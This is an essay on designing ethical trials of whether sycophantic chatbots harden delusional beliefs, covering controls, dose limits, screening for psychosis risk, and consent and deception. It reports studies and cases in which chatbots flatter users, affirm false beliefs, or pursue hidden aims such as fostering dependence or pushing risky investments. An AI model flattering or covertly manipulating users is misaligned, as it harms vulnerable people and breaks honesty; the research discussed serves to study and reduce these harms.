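Of the longer trials, Kirk and colleagues' had the most extensive safeguards. Every conversation had a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. Each week, participants received a debriefing with educational material about their topic. At the end, the researchers explained the purpose of the study and gave participants resources about relationships with AI. Participants used the button only for technical problems, and 93% said they had enjoyed the study.

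A button like this works for someone who is upset and knows why. Ms. A probably would not have pressed it on the night the chatbot told her she was at the edge of something. Fang and colleagues instead monitored daily use for extremes, which does not depend on the participant recognizing a problem. They saw no extreme use. They also listed sources of mental health support in the consent form and after every survey.

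| Trial | What the researchers varied | Exposure | Participants | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Whether the chatbot endorsed the user's side of a conflict | A single interaction | 2,405 | More sure of being right, less willing to make amends |
| Rathje and colleagues | Sycophantic or disagreeable chatbot | Brief political conversations | 3,285 | More extreme and certain attitudes with the sycophantic chatbot |
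| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none | 12 sessions in three weeks | 1,364 | Less satisfaction with social life, no difference in well-being between chatbots |
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and type of topic | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | 981 of 2,539 completed | Heavier users lonelier and more dependent |
| Kirk and colleagues | Five strengths of relationship-seeking | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday for four weeks | 2,028 | More attachment, no difference in well-being |

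None of the three longer trials reports screening participants for risk of psychosis. Kirk and colleagues excluded people who failed attention or engagement checks, Ibrahim and colleagues excluded those who failed an attention check or finished implausibly fast, and Fang and colleagues required participants to be adults and fluent in English. A representative sample of 2,000 adults almost certainly includes some people with a history of psychosis, but the researchers had no way to identify these participants, so they could not protect them or learn whether they reacted differently.

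None of the three trials reports a measure of delusional belief either. The closest is in Kirk and colleagues' trial, where a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot raised people's belief that AI systems really are conscious by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. About half of the 19 people whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied had discussed AI sentience. But many mentally healthy people wonder whether AI is conscious, and a slight shift in that opinion is far from a fixed false belief.

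Finding no average effect on well-being is only weak evidence against rare harm. Kirk and colleagues estimated that relationship-seeking changed average emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of 0.05 either way. Suppose the chatbot had made one person in 200 seriously ill and lowered that person's score by 3 standard deviations. About four of the roughly 800 people with relationship-seeking chatbots would have become ill, but the average would have fallen by only 3/200, or 0.015 standard deviations, well within the margin of error.

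Counting individual cases would have been more informative than comparing averages, but still limited. Even if the team had examined all 800 people and found nobody ill, they could have ruled out only risks above about one in 270, by the rule of three. People who became ill might also have stopped answering surveys. About 9% of those who started Kirk and colleagues' conversations did not reach the end. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, 61% of those who enrolled are missing from the final results. The researchers excluded anyone who missed three daily tasks in a row, which someone in a psychotic episode could easily do.

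The doses were also small compared with those in reported cases. Ibrahim and colleagues allowed at most 240 turns per person over three weeks, or about 480 messages. The logs that Moore and colleagues collected average more than 20,000 messages and 250 conversations per person, though the median conversation had only 14 messages. The trials therefore resemble many of the individual conversations in those logs, but not the combined exposure from hundreds of them or the few that ran very long.

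### Choosing what to compare with

A trial that compares only a sycophantic chatbot with a challenging one can't show whether the first strengthened people's beliefs or the second weakened them. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people who used the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people who used a neutral one. Without the neutral arm, the researchers would probably have attributed the difference to flattery, when it came largely from pushback.

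Cheng and colleagues' reading experiment has the same problem, because the alternative reply sided with a forum that thought the narrator was wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two teams measured different things, so their results do not contradict each other, but some of the effect in the reading experiment may have come from the criticism in the alternative reply.

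A neutral arm is therefore the best comparison for finding out what affirmation does. Building one takes some work because models tend to agree with users. Ibrahim and colleagues had one model write a reply, then used a second step to remove any remaining validation. An unmodified commercial chatbot would not be neutral. The one in Naveed and Fain's tests agreed with users' stated opinions 72% of the time on one set of questions where a neutral score was 50%.

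A neutral chatbot is harder to defend as the comparison once a participant has a paranoid belief. If someone writes that her neighbor is reading her thoughts, a chatbot that lists the reasons for and against could make the idea seem more credible. For vulnerable participants, the comparison should probably be a chatbot that responds as a sensible clinician would want, by taking the distress seriously without endorsing the belief. The trial would then measure the overall benefit of a safer chatbot rather than the effect of removing affirmation alone.

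Including a group with no chatbot lets researchers test a different question, whether using one matters at all. Such a group would have helped Fang and colleagues interpret the fall in loneliness. It is less useful for studying sycophancy, because many people in it will keep using their own chatbots, and all of them will know the researchers gave them nothing.

### Raising agreeableness or only lowering it

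Researchers can make a chatbot more agreeable than current products, or they can recruit people who already use an agreeable one and move half of them to a less agreeable version. The second design only lowers agreeableness, so it adds little risk. If sycophancy does cause delusions, the trial should prevent some cases without causing any.

Some evidence suggests that lowering a chatbot's agreeableness makes a larger difference than raising it. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. Participants' confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the version that put accuracy ahead of agreement, and in 3.6% with the ordinary model. Making the model more sycophantic than normal had no significant effect on how much people trusted, respected or enjoyed it. The study was small and the topics harmless, but it suggests that ordinary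 chatbots may already be agreeable enough to produce most of the effect of agreeableness.

The main objection is that researchers would leave the control group on a product they suspect of harming people. A doctor who believed a drug caused psychosis could not watch patients continue to take it. The usual reply is that the trial does not make participants worse off, because they would have used the product anyway. The trial does not add to their exposure, but researchers who are reading the conversations have to step in if they see someone in the control group becoming delusional, just as they would in the other arm. They could also offer everyone the less agreeable version at the end.

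The objection grows stronger as evidence accumulates that reducing sycophancy helps. Keeping half the participants on the existing product is reasonable while nobody knows whether the change helps, but once there is good evidence that it does, researchers should not keep people on the riskier version just to estimate the benefit more precisely.

The design also cannot show what happens at higher doses, which matters because companies sometimes release more agreeable chatbots by accident, as OpenAI did in April 2025. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment rose and then fell as the dose increased, but the belief that AI is really conscious rose roughly linearly. Nobody knows which pattern delusional beliefs would follow, so extrapolating from lower doses would be unsafe.

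A smaller contrast between arms also requires a larger trial, because the number of participants needed rises with the inverse square of the expected difference. Halving the difference means recruiting about four times as many people. Commercial chatbots vary widely, as the DelusionEval replays showed, so researchers could partly compensate by choosing a control product that is still very agreeable. Recruiting people who already use that product widens the contrast without the added exposure that would come from moving people onto it for the trial.

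Lowering agreeableness also carries some risk. Participants in Naveed and Fain's study rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying. In a month-long trial, people who disliked it might drop out or return to their usual chatbot, which would weaken the comparison. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, about 16% of those who chose to say goodbye to the coldest chatbot felt more negative about it afterward, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other strengths. The less agreeable version should therefore disagree more without becoming colder.

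On balance, researchers should run the trial that only lowers sycophancy before anything riskier. It can measure how much a practical remedy helps, and a clear result might make it unnecessary to expose anyone to more sycophancy. An unclear result would still show how much beliefs vary among people who use ordinary chatbots, which researchers would need to know to design any trial of higher doses.

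### Starting low

Researchers who raise the dose can follow early drug trials, which give a few volunteers a small amount and give others more only if the first group stays well. A chatbot trial could begin with 30 people who each have one ten-minute conversation, with the behavior being tested set close to its level in current products. The researchers would contact them the next day and again a week later. If nobody's beliefs had changed in a worrying way, a new group could have either a stronger version of the behavior or more conversations.

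It is better to change either the strength of the behavior or the amount of repetition at each step, because a team that raised both together could not tell which had caused a problem. In Kirk and colleagues' study, a month of conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot raised people's interest in future AI companionship, but a single session had no detectable effect on this a month later. Each step also needs new volunteers, since beliefs formed at a lower dose could carry over to a higher one. It needs its own randomized comparison group as well, because people who volunteer later may differ from those who volunteered first.

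The wait between steps matters as much as the size of each step. A belief might take days to affect someone's sleep or decisions, so researchers who move to the next step the following morning could miss harm caused by the last one.

Starting low protects people mainly against common harms. If all 30 people in a step stay well, the true risk could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three. A first step without harm justifies a slightly larger second step, but it does not show that the dose is safe for thousands of people.

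### Limits on topic, time and memory

The subject of a conversation can matter more than the chatbot's style. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, discussing emotional topics instead of politics raised people's reliance on the chatbot by 8.6 points, while a relationship-seeking style raised it by 2.7 points. Researchers who set λ but let participants talk about anything would leave much of the dose uncontrolled.

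Naveed and Fain blocked every topic except three policy questions so that the sycophantic versions could do no harm. That is sensible for a first test, but a trial limited to questions like plastic bags and the four-day week cannot show how agreement affects a frightening suspicion. Ibrahim and colleagues' list is a useful next step because it includes decisions with real consequences but leaves out the most dangerous subjects. A trial could start with such a list and add mild suspicions about other people, such as that a friend's short reply meant she was angry. Researchers would have little reason to encourage belief in a conspiracy against the participant.

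Limits on time are simple to enforce. Ibrahim and colleagues ended each session after 20 turns. Fang and colleagues set a minimum but no maximum, and one participant averaged nearly 28 minutes a day. Closing the chatbot overnight would also be sensible, since lost sleep recurs in the reported cases and can contribute to psychosis by itself. The trial then couldn't detect harm that chatbots do by keeping people awake, but researchers can study that separately, without encouraging anyone to stay up, by measuring how late people use their own chatbots.

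Whether to give the chatbot memory is a harder choice. In some reported cases, memory let a chatbot build on a user's earlier ideas, so removing it makes a trial less realistic. In Kirk and colleagues' study, memory had little effect on how much people liked the chatbot, but it raised their ratings of how conscious AI seemed by about 4.5 points. Starting each session afresh is the safer default. If researchers later add memory, they should use a dose they have already tested without it. They should also be able to erase a conversation that has gone badly, so that the chatbot does not bring up the same idea the next day.

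These limits apply only to the chatbot that the researchers provide. Researchers can ask participants each week about their use of other chatbots, and in a small trial they could also ask volunteers to share those conversations. Otherwise, they won't know the total dose each person received.

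## Screening participants

A level of chatbot agreement that is harmless to most people may be dangerous to someone close to a psychotic episode, so researchers can call a level safe only for a particular group. Teams that give ketamine or psychedelics to healthy volunteers face the same problem. They publish their exclusion criteria and explain how they check them, and most of these criteria would also suit a chatbot trial.

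### What drug studies check

Most of these studies exclude anyone who has had psychosis or mania. *Ketamine induces multiple individually distinct whole-brain functional connectivity signatures* (Moujaes, Ji and colleagues, 2024) went further and accepted nobody who had ever had a psychiatric diagnosis. Its 40 participants at Yale had a detailed telephone interview, an in-person clinical assessment and a doctor's examination before they were given ketamine. *Ketamine Alters Functional Gamma and Theta Resting-State Connectivity in Healthy Humans* (Curic, Andreou and colleagues, 2021), a study in Hamburg, used a structured diagnostic interview and a questionnaire on schizotypal traits, such as mild suspiciousness and odd beliefs.

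Interviewers learn only what applicants remember and choose to tell them. *Safety, feasibility, tolerability, and clinical effects of repeated psilocybin dosing* (Ching, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in obsessive-compulsive disorder in which applicants sign a release so that the team can read their medical records and speak to their doctors. A chatbot trial should require the same release for any arm that might make people ill, because someone who has been manic may not remember it as an illness. But even perfect records would miss many vulnerable people. At Vanderbilt, 61% of the patients whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis were in their first episode.

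Family history matters because vulnerability to psychosis runs in families. Moujaes and colleagues excluded people if a parent, sibling or child had a history of almost any psychiatric disorder, including depression. *DMT and harmala alkaloids*, a study of a psychedelic in healthy volunteers, excluded people if a parent, sibling or child had bipolar I disorder, the type that involves full mania. For schizophrenia and schizoaffective disorder, it also counted more distant relatives, such as grandparents and aunts. This rule would suit a chatbot trial better because it concentrates on the illnesses that researchers fear provoking.

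A single yes-or-no question about relatives is a poor check, since an applicant may know only that an uncle "had a breakdown". *Effects of Ketamine on Resting-State EEG Activity* used a separate structured interview to ask about relatives' illnesses. Ching and colleagues exclude people who do not know their family history, which would rule out many adopted people.

Someone with no diagnosis and healthy relatives can still be unwell at the time of screening. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Altered States of Consciousness Rating Scale (OAV)* (Studerus, Gamma and Vollenweider, 2010) pooled 43 studies from a Zurich laboratory that also excluded people with very unstable emotions. The cutoff was two standard deviations above average on a personality test, which would exclude roughly one person in 40.

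Ching and colleagues use a standard interview about suicidal thoughts and behavior, and exclude people who actively intend to kill themselves. The DMT study excluded anyone who had ever attempted suicide. The stricter rule is better for an arm that makes the chatbot more agreeable, because a chatbot that affirms whatever a user says may also affirm hopelessness. Researchers can ask these questions online, but someone must read the answers promptly and be ready to call.

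Moujaes and colleagues excluded people who used psychoactive drugs and confirmed participants' answers with a urine test. A chatbot trial should also ask about prescribed stimulants, since Ms. A was taking methylphenidate as prescribed. *Psychological Screening for Exceptional Environments*, an account of screening for a sleep laboratory, recommends excluding anyone who has ever had a prescription for stimulants or several other psychiatric drugs, even if the person thinks the prescription was unnecessary. Excluding people who take stimulants now or took them recently would probably be enough for a chatbot trial.

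A chatbot trial that lasts weeks needs a screening criterion for sleep. Moujaes and colleagues had none, and arguably did not need one, because their volunteers received ketamine under observation on a single day. *Experimental Sleep Deprivation Results in Diminished Perceptual Stability Independently of Psychosis Proneness* found that going without sleep made people's perception less stable whether or not they were prone to psychosis, so researchers should ask everyone about sleep. They should ask again before every session, because a doctor who slept well in the week she enrolled may be on call three weeks later. Moujaes and colleagues similarly gave volunteers a breathalyzer test on the morning of the infusion, although they had already asked them about alcohol.

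Age limits vary widely between studies. The Yale study accepted people aged 21 to 60, the DMT study set a minimum age of 25, and *Safety, tolerability, pharmacokinetics, and pharmacodynamics of low dose lysergic acid diethylamide (LSD)* enrolled only people aged 55 to 75. Buck and Maheux note that the early symptoms of schizophrenia typically appear between the late teens and the mid-twenties. A first chatbot trial could reduce the risk by recruiting only people over 30, but it would exclude many of the people who most need protection from chatbots.

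Ching and colleagues require each participant in their drug study to name an adult who will stay in regular contact, help in an emergency and possibly tell the team about changes in the participant's mood or behavior. They require this even though staff are in the room during drug sessions. It is a good rule for studies in which people use a chatbot alone at home, but it excludes people who have nobody to name, who may be especially likely to rely on a chatbot for company.

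The Yale criteria would have excluded Ms. A because of her depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but she could have enrolled if researchers had asked only about past psychosis and mania.

### Short questionnaires

Interviewing every applicant to a large online trial would be expensive, so researchers would probably begin with a questionnaire. One option is the PQ-16, which has 16 true-or-false statements, mostly about unusual perceptions and suspicious or strange thoughts. It screens for people at clinical high risk of psychosis, who usually have weaker or briefer versions of psychotic symptoms, or a family history of psychosis together with a marked decline in how well they cope. Between 10% and 50% of this group develop psychosis within two to five years, according to *Using Online Screening in the General Population to Detect Participants* (McDonald, Christoforidou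 and colleagues, 2018).

Another option is the Peters Delusions Inventory, which asks questions such as "Do you ever feel as if there is a conspiracy against you?" People who answer yes then rate how distressing the idea is, how much they think about it and how firmly they believe it. Researchers could repeat the questions later to see whether participants held a belief more firmly, which makes this inventory more useful than the PQ-16 for a sycophancy trial.

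A questionnaire's sensitivity is the share of at-risk people it correctly identifies, and its specificity is the share of other people it correctly clears. *Screening the Community for Individuals at Clinical High Risk (CHR) for Psychosis* (Loch, Ara and colleagues, 2025) reports that both were 87% for the PQ-16 in its original Dutch test, among 420 young adults seeking mental health care.

The results are much worse outside clinics. McDonald and colleagues put the PQ-16 online in Scotland, advertised it mainly to students and the public, and interviewed 356 of the people who took it. At the usual cutoff of six statements, sensitivity was 81% but specificity was only 44%. Most of the interviewees had already scored above a cutoff, which makes the specificity look lower than it is. But 52.3% of everyone who took the questionnaire scored above the PQ-16 cutoff, so it would exclude many people.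 Loch and colleagues interviewed people in São Paulo who had not sought help, and found a sensitivity of 86.7% and a specificity of 54.2% at a cutoff of eight. Their sample was small, and the specificity could plausibly have been anywhere from 29% to 91%.

The Peters inventory appears more accurate. Preti, Siddi and Petretto (2007), in *The psychometric discriminative properties of the Peters et al Delusions Inventory*, found a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 79%. *The Community Assessment of Psychic Experiences* reports 75% and 88% for another questionnaire. But both studies tested whether a questionnaire could separate patients with a psychotic illness from healthy people. Researchers running a trial can often identify those patients by asking about their diagnoses. They need a questionnaire mainly to find people who haven't been diagnosed, and neither study shows how well these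 questionnaires find them.

### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a trial and 2% of them, or 200, are at high risk. That is close to the 1.7% that Loch and colleagues cite from a review of community studies. If a questionnaire has 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity, then:

- it catches 0.85 × 200 = 170 of the people at risk and misses 30;
- it wrongly excludes 0.15 × 9,800 = 1,470 of the others;
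- the share of exclusions that are correct is 170 ÷ (170 + 1,470), or about one in ten.

The table repeats the calculation with the published figures for the PQ-16.

| Sensitivity and specificity | At risk and caught | At risk and missed | Wrongly excluded | Share of exclusions that are correct | Share of admitted people at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% and 85% (assumed) | 170 | 30 | 1,470 | 10.4% | 0.36% |
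| 87% and 87% (Dutch patients) | 174 | 26 | 1,274 | 12.0% | 0.30% |
| 86.7% and 54.2% (Loch and colleagues) | 173 | 27 | 4,488 | 3.7% | 0.50% |
| 81% and 44% (McDonald and colleagues) | 162 | 38 | 5,488 | 2.9% | 0.87% |

With the online figures, researchers would turn away more than half of the applicants, and only about one exclusion in 35 would be correct. The same questionnaire would be right more often in a group where more people are at risk. *Symptom Overlap and Screening for Symptoms of Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder and Psychosis Risk* reports that 44% of positive results in a clinical sample were correct, compared with 12% in the table for the same sensitivity and specificity. To produce the 44%, roughly one in ten people would have to be at risk, rather than the one in 50 used in the table.

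When a trial has plenty of applicants, excluding too many people is less dangerous than admitting someone who is at risk. If researchers enrolled 200 people who had passed the online questionnaire, they should expect about two of them to be at high risk.

An interview could find most of those two if researchers interview the right people. Clinics looking for patients interview those who score high, and *Improving the Detection of Individuals at Clinical Risk for Psychosis* recommends the same approach for finding people at risk in the community. Researchers running a trial have the opposite aim, so they should interview the people who score low and are about to enroll. In *The diagnostic accuracy of screening for psychosis spectrum disorders* (Savill, Loewy and colleagues, 2024), trained staff without advanced degrees interviewed people by telephone for 90 minutes. At that length, interviewing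 200 people would take 300 hours, while interviewing all 5,650 people whom the online questionnaire excluded would take about 8,500.

The people wrongly excluded may also differ from those who remain. Savill and colleagues tested the PQ-B, a similar questionnaire that also measures distress, on patients at primary care clinics in California. Of the 34 people who scored high but had no psychotic condition, 31 had low mood, 30 had anxiety and 19 had been through a trauma or crisis. Many patients had come to these clinics for help with such problems, which partly explains the high numbers. Even so, a trial that excludes every high scorer may be left with participants who have unusually few of these problems.

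Researchers also have to decide what to tell people they exclude. Telling people that a questionnaire showed they were at risk of psychosis would frighten many of them for no reason, and Loch and colleagues warn about stigma and fear among those wrongly identified. It is better to say that the study is not suitable for everyone and give all excluded applicants the same information about finding help. Some of them will need more help than this. In their interviews, McDonald and colleagues found eight people who were already psychotic and had never been in contact with mental health services. A chatbot trial should have a clinician ready to see such people, even though they will never use the chatbot.

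### Recruiting heavy users

A trial that only lowers a chatbot's agreeableness has to recruit people who already use an agreeable one. Buck and Maheux's survey of young adults suggests that this group would include a larger share of vulnerable people than the general population. Of the 113 respondents who used chatbots several times a day, 53 (47%) scored above the cutoff for elevated risk on the PQ-B, compared with 188 (26%) of the 732 who used them less often.

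These percentages overstate how many people are at risk. More than a quarter of the whole sample scored above the cutoff, far more than the roughly 1.7% clinicians would probably identify. The difference between heavy and light users is more informative than either figure alone.

Frequency also seems to matter more than the length of a typical session. In the results, 13.3% of the elevated-risk group and 10.4% of the low-risk group usually talked for more than 30 minutes at a time, which is not a significant difference. However, the analysis grouped everyone above 30 minutes together, so it cannot distinguish a 40-minute chat from one that lasts all night. The paper's abstract does list use of more than 30 minutes a day among the differences between the groups, but the question was about minutes per session.

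A team that recruited 1,000 people like these heavy users should expect about 470 to score above the cutoff. Excluding them all would remove nearly half the sample and leave the heavy users who least resemble the reported cases. Admitting them without an interview would expose many more vulnerable people to the experiment than recruiting from the general public would. Interviewing every heavy user avoids both problems, and researchers should budget for it when they recruit this group.

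Researchers should also ask what participants use the chatbot for. In the elevated-risk group, 46.5% said they regarded an AI system as a therapist, compared with 22% of the low-risk group. Such a person could lose a source of support even by moving to a safer chatbot, so researchers need to know how participants use the chatbot before making the switch.

Some drug researchers prefer experienced users because they have already tolerated the drug. *The Acute Effects of the Atypical Dissociative Hallucinogen Salvinorin A* admitted only people who had taken hallucinogens at least ten times, and still excluded those with a personal or family history of psychosis. Experience is less reassuring with chatbots, because someone who had a bad experience with a hallucinogen would probably stop taking it, whereas someone developing a delusion may talk to a chatbot more. Recruiting only experienced users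 would also leave out people like Ms. A, who first used a chatbot in the days when she became ill.

### Whether to exclude vulnerable people

Excluding people at risk protects them, but it also changes what the trial can show. Suppose a month with a very agreeable chatbot makes 5% of at-risk people psychotic and harms nobody else. It would make ten of the 10,000 unscreened applicants in the example ill, or one in 1,000. If researchers first used the questionnaire with 85% sensitivity and specificity, they would admit 8,360 people, including 30 at risk, and would expect one or two to become ill, or about one in 5,600.

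The screening would have spared eight or nine people a psychotic episode. But a company that applied the trial's result to its own unscreened users would underestimate the danger more than fivefold. The Yale safety record for ketamine has the same limitation. Volunteers for such studies can also be unusual in other ways. In the Zurich studies, about 93% of the drug sessions were with university students or graduates.

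Including vulnerable people would give a more relevant answer, but it would require much stronger safeguards and a stronger justification. Each participant would need a clinician who knows them and can see them quickly, and a relative or friend who would notice a change. The researchers would also have to show that they could not answer the question by studying healthier people, which is the standard the National Bioethics Advisory Commission set in its final recommendations. This would be very hard to show for a study arm that makes a chatbot more agreeable before anyone had tried the same dose on healthier people.

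There is nevertheless a good case that excluding everyone with a psychiatric diagnosis is unfair. A diagnosis is a crude guide to risk. Someone who had a phobia at 15 may be in less danger than someone with no diagnosis who has started to think that his colleagues are following him. The evidence for the usual exclusions is also thin. *Reconsidering evidence for psychedelic-induced psychosis* finds that psychedelic studies exclude people with schizophrenia, psychosis or bipolar disorder mainly on the basis of case reports. If researchers always exclude these people, they can't collect the data that could show whether the exclusion is necessary.

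People with these diagnoses already use chatbots. If no trial includes them, companies will adjust their products using evidence from everyone else. A less agreeable chatbot that only irritates a healthy person might help someone with bipolar disorder, or it might feel like a rejection and lead them to stop seeking help. Automatic exclusion can also be insulting, because it treats a diagnosis as proof that a person can't weigh a risk. James McNulty, who had bipolar disorder, made a similar complaint to the commission in 1998.

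These arguments are strongest for trials that might help participants. People excluded from a trial of a safer chatbot lose a possible benefit and a chance to influence how companies design the product, but they lose neither if they are excluded from an arm designed to affirm paranoid ideas. Thin evidence is also a reason for caution when the feared harm is a psychotic episode. So researchers should exclude people with a history of psychosis or mania from arms in which the chatbot is made to agree more, but not from every trial. They should not exclude people for diagnoses with no clear connection to psychosis unless an interviewer finds a particular danger.

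### Recruiting in stages

Recruiting in stages lets researchers see how the agreeable chatbot affects healthy participants before giving it to vulnerable ones. This takes longer than recruiting everyone at once and comparing the two groups.

Researchers would start with healthy volunteers who meet the strict criteria and pass an interview. If the agreeable chatbot clearly hardened their beliefs, companies might have enough evidence to act without anyone more vulnerable being exposed to it. If it had no effect, the researchers would have learned little about vulnerable people. In the Maryland studies, ketamine raised symptoms by similar amounts in patients and healthy people, but nobody knows whether chatbots would also change the beliefs of both groups by similar amounts.

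The next volunteers would be people with mild traits, such as occasional suspicious ideas that they can still question. Many of the people whom a questionnaire wrongly excludes would be suitable. In São Paulo, 99 of the 174 high scorers whom Loch and colleagues interviewed turned out not to be at clinical high risk. Researchers would give this group only doses that the healthy volunteers had tolerated, then estimate whether the effect grows with the strength of the trait:

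change in belief = a + (b × arm) + (c × trait score) + (d × arm × trait score)

Here "arm" is 1 for the agreeable chatbot and 0 for the comparison, b is the effect of agreement on someone with a trait score of zero, and d is the extra effect for each additional point. If b were 2 and d were 0.5, agreement would shift belief by 2 points in someone with a score of zero and by 6 points in someone with a score of 8. A large d would be a reason not to go any further, but a small one would be only mildly reassuring, because the pattern might change among people with stronger symptoms. Estimating d also takes many participants, since showing that an effect differs between two halves of a sample requires about four times as many people as showing an average effect of the same size.

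Patients with a history of psychosis would join only arms that researchers expect to help them. Ching and colleagues' psilocybin protocol is a useful model because everyone in it can receive the treatment. Half start immediately, and the other half wait seven weeks and start if they are still eligible. In a chatbot trial, all the patients would switch to a less agreeable chatbot, but a randomly chosen half would switch several weeks later. Until then, they would keep their usual chatbots and serve as the comparison group. If a patient got worse while waiting, the researchers would have to offer the safer chatbot and clinical help at once, even though this would make the comparison somewhat less precise.

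## Consent, concealment and debriefing

Researchers have to decide how much to tell people who pass screening before asking them to take part. Participants who know the chatbot will flatter them may discount every compliment, and the trial would then measure how flattery affects people who expect it. If researchers say only that the study involves testing a chatbot, participants will probably behave more naturally, but they won't have agreed to the main risk, which is that the chatbot could strengthen a false belief.

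She may not notice the flattery on her own, either. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily noticed invasions of privacy and commercial bias but often missed flattery and politeness or accepted them as normal.

### How much to tell participants

Researchers have four main options.

| Approach | What participants learn before agreeing | What they learn only afterward |
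|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | The risk, and which chatbot they will use | Nothing important |
| Disclosure of the risk but not the arm | The risk, and that chance decides which chatbot they get | Which chatbot they had |
| Authorized deception | That the researchers will conceal something | What the researchers concealed |
| Concealment with later debriefing | A partial or false account of the study | That the researchers concealed something, and what it was |

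With full disclosure, participants in the two arms have different expectations as well as different chatbots. If one group's beliefs hardened more, researchers couldn't tell how much of the difference was due to the chatbot rather than the disclosure.

Researchers can disclose the risk and still compare the chatbots fairly if all participants read the same description of it and none are told which chatbot they were assigned. Volunteers in placebo-controlled drug studies join on these terms. Participants may still guess, so researchers should ask them at the end which chatbot they think they had.

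In authorized deception, participants agree to have something concealed from them without knowing what it is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used it to study whether people learn to distrust a chatbot that argues for wrong answers to science and logic questions. Participants read in the consent form that the study required some deception, which the researchers would explain afterward.

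Researchers can also conceal an experiment's purpose and debrief participants afterwards. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), participants thought they were judging how useful a cybersecurity chatbot was. They were actually using two chatbots, one of which gave deliberately wrong advice. The researchers then revealed this, taught everyone the correct advice and asked them to sign the real consent form. Anyone who refused could have their data deleted and keep their full pay.

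That is a considerate way to run a deceptive study, but signing afterward gives people control only over their data, because they have already been exposed. This matters little if the harm is a bad password tip that a short presentation can correct, but a great deal if someone has spent a month becoming surer that her sister is stealing from her.

If any arm of a study could make people ill, researchers should tell participants about the risk but not which arm they are in. US rules don't allow researchers to conceal such a risk, since a review board can alter consent requirements only for minimal-risk studies. Researchers can still ask participants to let them withhold some details that don't affect the risk, such as which of their answers the team will analyze.

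### Authorized deception in practice

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) describes its study as authorized deception. The 1,035 participants, in the United States and Britain, each chose an everyday question and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In four of the six arms, the chatbot had a hidden aim. Some of these aims were benign and others were harmful, such as making the user more dependent on the chatbot or steering them toward risky investments.

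Participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Ratings moved up or down by about 16 points on average. The odds of shifting toward the harmful belief were about twice as high for people whose chatbot had a harmful aim as for others.

Before agreeing, participants read that they might encounter "mild persuasive language" and that "we will not describe all study details up front". Shen and colleagues revealed the hidden aim in a full debriefing at the end and gave participants contact details for the team and the ethics board. They also excluded self-harm, illegal activity and severe coercion from the conversations. They acknowledge that these limits may have led them to underestimate how strongly chatbots can manipulate people when more is at stake.

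The limits were sensible, but they did more to restrict the topics than to reduce the risk to any one participant. Participants could choose the question "I feel lonely and like I have no one to talk to", which was paired with the harmful aim of increasing dependence on the chatbot. Someone who really was lonely could find that conversation more than mildly persuasive.

The consent form also didn't warn participants that the chatbot might work against their interests. It said only that the researchers were withholding some details. A board could reasonably accept this for a ten-turn conversation on a restricted topic. But someone considering a month-long trial would need to be told explicitly that the chatbot might strengthen a suspicion about her family.

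### What a warning changes

Researchers often conceal the nature of a chatbot because they expect disclosure to ruin the experiment. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, provide the most direct evidence on whether it would. They recruited 2,800 people and analyzed data from 2,610. Each participant discussed a real personal conflict for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. The chat window had one of four designs:

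- no banner;
- a banner stating that the chatbot was AI and not human;
- a banner warning that it might agree with users "even when you are wrong";
- the same warning, with a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The banner stayed on the screen throughout the conversation. The plain AI label had no detectable effect. Both warnings about sycophancy made people trust the chatbot less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, but these effects were small, between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. People who saw the warnings were still about as sure that they had been in the right, and about as willing to repair the relationship, as people who saw no banner.

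The warnings may still have a small protective effect. The data are compatible with them reducing people's certainty by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the team had decided beforehand that only changes below 0.15 would be too small to matter. Because all participants used the sycophantic chatbot and none used a neutral one, the trial also can't show what share of the chatbot's influence a warning removes.

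If a warning displayed throughout the conversation barely weakens the effect, one that participants read before the study probably won't spoil the experiment. But it may also do little to protect them. A review board should still require a warning, because people can't refuse a risk they don't know about, but it shouldn't treat the warning as a safeguard for those who accept. They still need screening, a limited dose and someone watching for signs of harm.

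Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why the warnings failed. Sycophancy may work by making people feel understood and cared for, and the warnings did not reduce those feelings. People may also assume that a general warning applies to somebody else. For example, a participant can believe that chatbots flatter people and still think this one is right about her boss.

Two other studies also suggest that chatbots can persuade people who have been warned. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100 in the standard version and by 9.1 points when the researchers told participants beforehand that the chatbot would try to change their minds. The difference could easily be due to chance, though the study could reliably detect only a loss of more than about half the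 effect. Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues knew to expect some deception. When nobody told them which answers were correct, a chatbot that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time. The study had no comparison group without the notice, so the notice may have made some difference.

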